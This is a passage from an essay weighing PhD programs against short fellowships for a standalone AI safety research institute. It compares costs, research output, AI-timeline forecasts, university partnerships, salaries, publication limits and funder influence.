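| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhD students, Janelia's ratio | 7 | 1.4 | 5 years | $292,000 | $0.4 million |
| PhD students, three per PI | 45 | 9 | 5 years | $292,000 | $2.6 million |
| Postdocs, two per PI | 30 | 10 | 3 years | $240,000 | $2.4 million |
| Fellows, two per PI twice a year | 30, for half the year | 60 | 3 months | $19,200 | $1.2 million |

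The two rows for PhD students apply whether the institute uses joint appointments, a joint program or its own degree, once the arrangement is running. Offering its own degree would add the fixed costs of a school. Nine new students a year would be just enough to justify those costs, but the one or two a year it would have at Janelia's ratio would be far too few.

Trainees' pay is only part of the cost. Simons Foundation's *New $70M Philanthropic Effort Creates 120 Research Positions Across New York* (2026) describes a program that will spend up to about $583,000 on each early-career post. That is more than twice three years of Arc's minimum postdoc pay, although the posts may last longer and the money may cover more than salaries. Administration is also expensive. RESI advertised its first operations lead job at $160,000 to $230,000 a year, as much as the stipends of three or four PhD students.

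Computing could cost more than stipends. According to MATS, its monthly computing budget for each fellow roughly doubled to $8,000 in autumn 2026, and the limit on technical tracks will double again to $16,000 in January 2027. Three months at that limit would cost $48,000 per fellow. Five years at that limit would cost $960,000 per PhD student, more than three times the student's stipend over the same period. Few students would need the maximum every month, but an institute would find it hard to promise five years of support when computing budgets can quadruple within a year.

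### Why a fellow and a graduate are not equivalent

The fellowship trains 60 people a year and the PhD program graduates only nine, but the PhD students do more research. The 45 students do about 36 years of research annually, if nine of them are first-year students taking courses at a university, while the 60 fellows do a total of 15. By graduation, each student has spent four years in a lab, compared with three months for a fellow.

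PhD students have more time than fellows, which changes what they learn. They can choose a bad question, realize it, find a better one and defend the result before a committee, whereas a fellow usually works on a question that a mentor has already judged promising. Some fellows already have a PhD or years of engineering experience, so a program that counts them as newly trained takes credit for training they got elsewhere.

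A fairer comparison would count the people who become able to lead research because of their training. Nobody seems to have measured this for either group. Sixty fellows would match nine graduates if each fellow were 15% as likely as each graduate to gain this ability from their training. For example, if 60% of graduates gained it, 9% of fellows would have to.

At Janelia's ratio, the fellows would need to be only about 2% as likely. It is therefore hard for a very small PhD program to produce more researchers than fellowships do, even if its graduates are excellent.

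The fellowship figures also assume that everyone leaves after three months. If 75% of fellows stayed for an average of nine more months, roughly as they do at MATS, the institute would average about 49 trainees at a time instead of 15. Each PI would then supervise more than three people, as in the larger PhD program, and much of the saving in supervisors' time would disappear.

A shorter PhD would be of limited help. *Will AI help you earn a degree in 2 years* (Ho, 2026) argues that AI tools could make university programs much shorter. If the institute's 45 students finished in three years, 15 would graduate each year. But the partner university would decide whether to allow that, and faster experiments don't necessarily help students develop judgment faster.

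### How the time horizon changes the ranking

Suppose the institute starts from nothing and either admits nine PhD students a year, who spend their first year on courses, or takes 60 fellows a year, who all leave after three months. How the two options compare depends most on how long the field will need human researchers.

| Time since launch | PhD graduates | Research by PhD students | Fellows trained | Research by fellows |
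| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 0 | 27 years | 180 | 45 years |
| 5 years | 9 | 90 years | 300 | 75 years |
| 10 years | 54 | 270 years | 600 | 150 years |

If human research stops mattering after three years, fellowships are better on both measures. But the students' total research time overtakes the fellows' during the fifth year and is nearly twice as large by the tenth. A year of a student's work is probably also worth more, because fellows spend much of their short stay learning what their mentor is doing.

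Joint appointments could change the three-year result. If the institute recruited professors who already had labs, as Arc did with Hani Goodarzi, those professors might bring students who had finished their courses. Forty-five such students would do about 135 student-years of research over three years, as long as new students replaced those who graduated. Moving students would add few researchers overall, but it could shift some students toward safety work.

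### The case against a five-year plan

A student who started a PhD in fall 2027 would finish around 2032. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By their definition, a company with such AI would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best researchers without AI.

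If they are right, the first students might still be doing coursework. The group also estimates a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks, including the safety research those students hoped to do.

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from below 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the August figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate, part of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, relies on ratings by the company's own models and covers work under human supervision.

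Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, argued against long career plans in a talk at Stanford in June 2026. He said that artificial general intelligence could arrive within three years, and that a simple prompt to a new model might soon beat a result that took a researcher two years. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), he concluded that the path from PhD to postdoc to tenure is no longer a safe default. He still encouraged young people to work on AI safety and interpretability, and to choose problems that better models would help them with.

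MATS calls reducing the risks of AI one of the world's most urgent and talent-constrained challenges, and it has moved to three cohorts a year to expand. Short programs fit this view well because someone who finishes a fellowship in 2027 can take a safety job while companies are still deciding how to build and control AI systems.

### The case for long training

Forecasts like these can change a lot within the first year of a PhD. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little change. The large shift came less than three months later.

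The main reason for that shift was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of the AI-driven speedup this implied below 4%. All three updates moved the dates earlier, so the group's record is no reason to expect AI to arrive later than it forecasts, but it shows how quickly new evidence can overturn a plan.

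Outsiders can't fully check that evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The AI Futures Project also warned that it had published quickly and might have made modeling errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to change its main conclusions.

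Phillip Isola, who advises PhD students at MIT, argues in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026) that students don't need to know what the world will look like in five years. Isola describes their job as seeking the frontier of knowledge and moving with it. Next year's AI may also depend on work that students do this year. Isola has an interest in students continuing to apply, but the point about flexibility is sound. A student can change topics or leave for a job, while an institute that has promised five years of support can't easily back out.

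In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave, who runs the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that a PhD is a strong way to learn to develop and evaluate research ideas. People need these skills to lead research, and research leaders are among the hardest people to find in AI safety. Gleave thinks independent research and engineering jobs usually teach these skills much less well.

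A reader replied that many PhD advisors don't produce clear, honest work, and that almost any other job would be better preparation than working for one of them. Gleave largely agreed but thought there were enough good advisors for students to find one. An institute could reduce the risk of bad advising by choosing its PIs partly for how well they mentor. Few short programs can observe a person's mentoring for long.

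*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues that how well a PhD suits someone may matter more than any forecast of AI timelines. A fellowship can help people find out whether a PhD would suit them. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* recommends that people apply if they have just finished a program like MATS and have no firm plans, because a PhD is a good place to develop a plan. An institute could use its own fellowships the way universities use rotations, and offer PhD places to the few fellows who would benefit most from four more years.

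### Who will judge research by AI

Both sides expect AI to do more of the routine work, so they disagree partly about how long people can usefully check it. Chu expects governments and companies to value trustworthy people who can keep up with AI and direct it (*In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever*, 2026). Isola thinks people will want human experts involved even if AI becomes smarter than those experts. But the experts may not be able to find the AI's mistakes.

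Resolution's founders give a more specific reason to train people for years. They write that researchers need judgment to decide which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that people acquire it through long experience and intensive mentorship. When Resolution launched, they thought AI clearly had less of this judgment than the best human researchers, and they expected some of its mistakes to be very hard to catch. This is a good argument for training more people, though Resolution doesn't plan to do so.

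AI also makes it harder to tell who has that judgment. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out that AI helps people prove theorems and write papers, so a department can't easily tell what a candidate contributed. He adds that recommendation letters are less informative too, because AI seems to write many of them.

Other academics have reached similar conclusions. In *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, Lemire (2026) thinks someone who isn't a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good mathematics thesis in a few weeks. *What Counts as Impact?* (Turner, 2026) quotes the biologist Ran Blekhman's warning that people can now easily generate a plausible paper without doing any research.

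This makes both fellowships and PhDs less valuable to the people who complete them. A fellow's main product is often a single paper. A PhD graduate has several papers and a supervisor who has watched them solve problems for years. If employers can trust that supervisor, the PhD becomes more valuable relative to the fellowship.

In a hiring statement that Fortnow recommends, a group of theoretical computer science faculty ask departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works dated July 2026 or later, along with any earlier works, and to test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. One suggested test is a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the research at a board. An institute could have each fellow and PhD student finish with a similar talk to outside researchers, which would cost little and help trainees who have done good work but published few papers.

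### Would computer science departments agree?

Arc's university partners gave its PIs posts in established fields such as genetics and biochemistry. A safety institute would mostly need computer science or mathematics departments to do the same, and they don't seem to have tried this yet.

Departments hire people who study how AI works, so the subject is probably not the problem. Two research fellows at Harvard's Kempner Institute recently left for faculty roles. One, Naomi Saphra, works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The other, Alex Damian, became an assistant professor at MIT with a joint appointment in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science. A department could get a similar colleague from a safety institute and let the institute pay for the research.

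Departments might be less comfortable with how some institutes publish. MAISI plans to skip peer review when necessary and release ideas through lecture notes or blogs. Tsimerman says its founders aren't interested in credit. Ignoring credit is easy for a Fields Medalist, but a young researcher needs it to win a department's vote. RESI also values sharing ideas over publishing first, but it promises to support junior researchers' credit and careers.

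The easiest way for an institute to supervise PhD students is to recruit professors who can keep their university posts. RESI says local faculty lead its research, so some of its scientists may already be able to supervise students at their own universities. Resolution's Daniel Murfet instead gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on AI safety, which can make it harder to supervise PhD students.

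### Competing with company salaries

AI companies can outbid universities even for beginners. *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) reports a stipend for Anthropic's fellows that would come to about $200,000 over a full year. That is well within the nine-month salary range Stanford advertised for a tenured bioengineering professor who would also work at Arc.

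University pay rules make the gap harder to close. MIT FutureTech, a research group, advertised a $65,000 to $75,000 postdoc that included AI safety work and added, "MIT HR set these salaries, unfortunately". A standalone institute can pay its postdocs and fellows more, but it has less freedom with PhD students because the partner university may want them paid on the same scale as their classmates.

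An institute probably can't match company pay for everyone, but it can offer other things, such as independence. Resolution's founders chose to stay independent partly because they might find that alignment is very difficult, and they thought it would be easier to raise the alarm from outside a company. Some researchers will accept less money for that freedom. Others will leave halfway through a PhD, so the institute in the example with 15 PIs would produce fewer than nine graduates a year.

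### Open theses and restricted findings

PhD students need results they can publish, but some of the most useful safety research depends on confidential information. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in one METR assessment, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR's staff could still report their main conclusions, but a student who had spent two years on the assessment might have too little left for a thesis.

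Some findings are risky to publish because others could misuse them. Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly by default, after a review for this risk. A university partner would probably want to know who does the review, how long it can take and what happens to a student whose main result fails it.

The institute could give each student at least one project that needs no restricted access, set a deadline for reviews, and leave the most sensitive work to permanent staff. These measures would protect students' progress toward a degree, but would keep them away from some of the work they came to learn. Postdocs face a milder version of the same problem because they already have a doctorate but still need published work to compete for academic jobs.

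### Influence from donors and companies

Most funding for training gives the funder some influence over the trainees. The clearest example is a condition in the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*. Fellows acknowledge the institute's view that working for a company that is racing to build superhuman AI and not pushing for strong binding regulation harms humanity, even if they work on a safety team. They agree that if they join such a company within two years of finishing, they will donate half their gross pay, including stock, to a charity that both they and the institute accept. The list of such companies includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

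The Future of Life Institute says it wants a research community free from financial conflicts of interest. But AI companies do much of the field's research, so its pledge discourages people from taking some of the best-paid safety jobs. A university partner might refuse to let an institute set such terms for its students. By contrast, many people in Anthropic's fellowship go on to join the company.

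Company money can also be short-term. Mace AI is paying for a doctoral student in an AI safety lab at the University of Virginia for the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew (Mace AI, 2026; UVA School of Data Science, *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*, 2026). There is no sign that the company has tried to influence the research, but a student who needs a sponsor to renew every year has a reason to avoid results that might embarrass the sponsor.

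Even independent nonprofits may depend indirectly on AI companies' success. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of safety funding depended on AI companies selling shares to the public. If those shares fell in value, an institute's budget could shrink while its students were midway through their degrees.

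An institute can protect students from much of this by setting aside the money for a whole PhD before it admits anyone. In the example with 15 PIs, stipends for each class of nine would cost about $2.6 million, and tuition, insurance and computing would be extra. The institute could give the money to the university to hold, so that neither a donor nor the institute could withdraw it because of what a student found.
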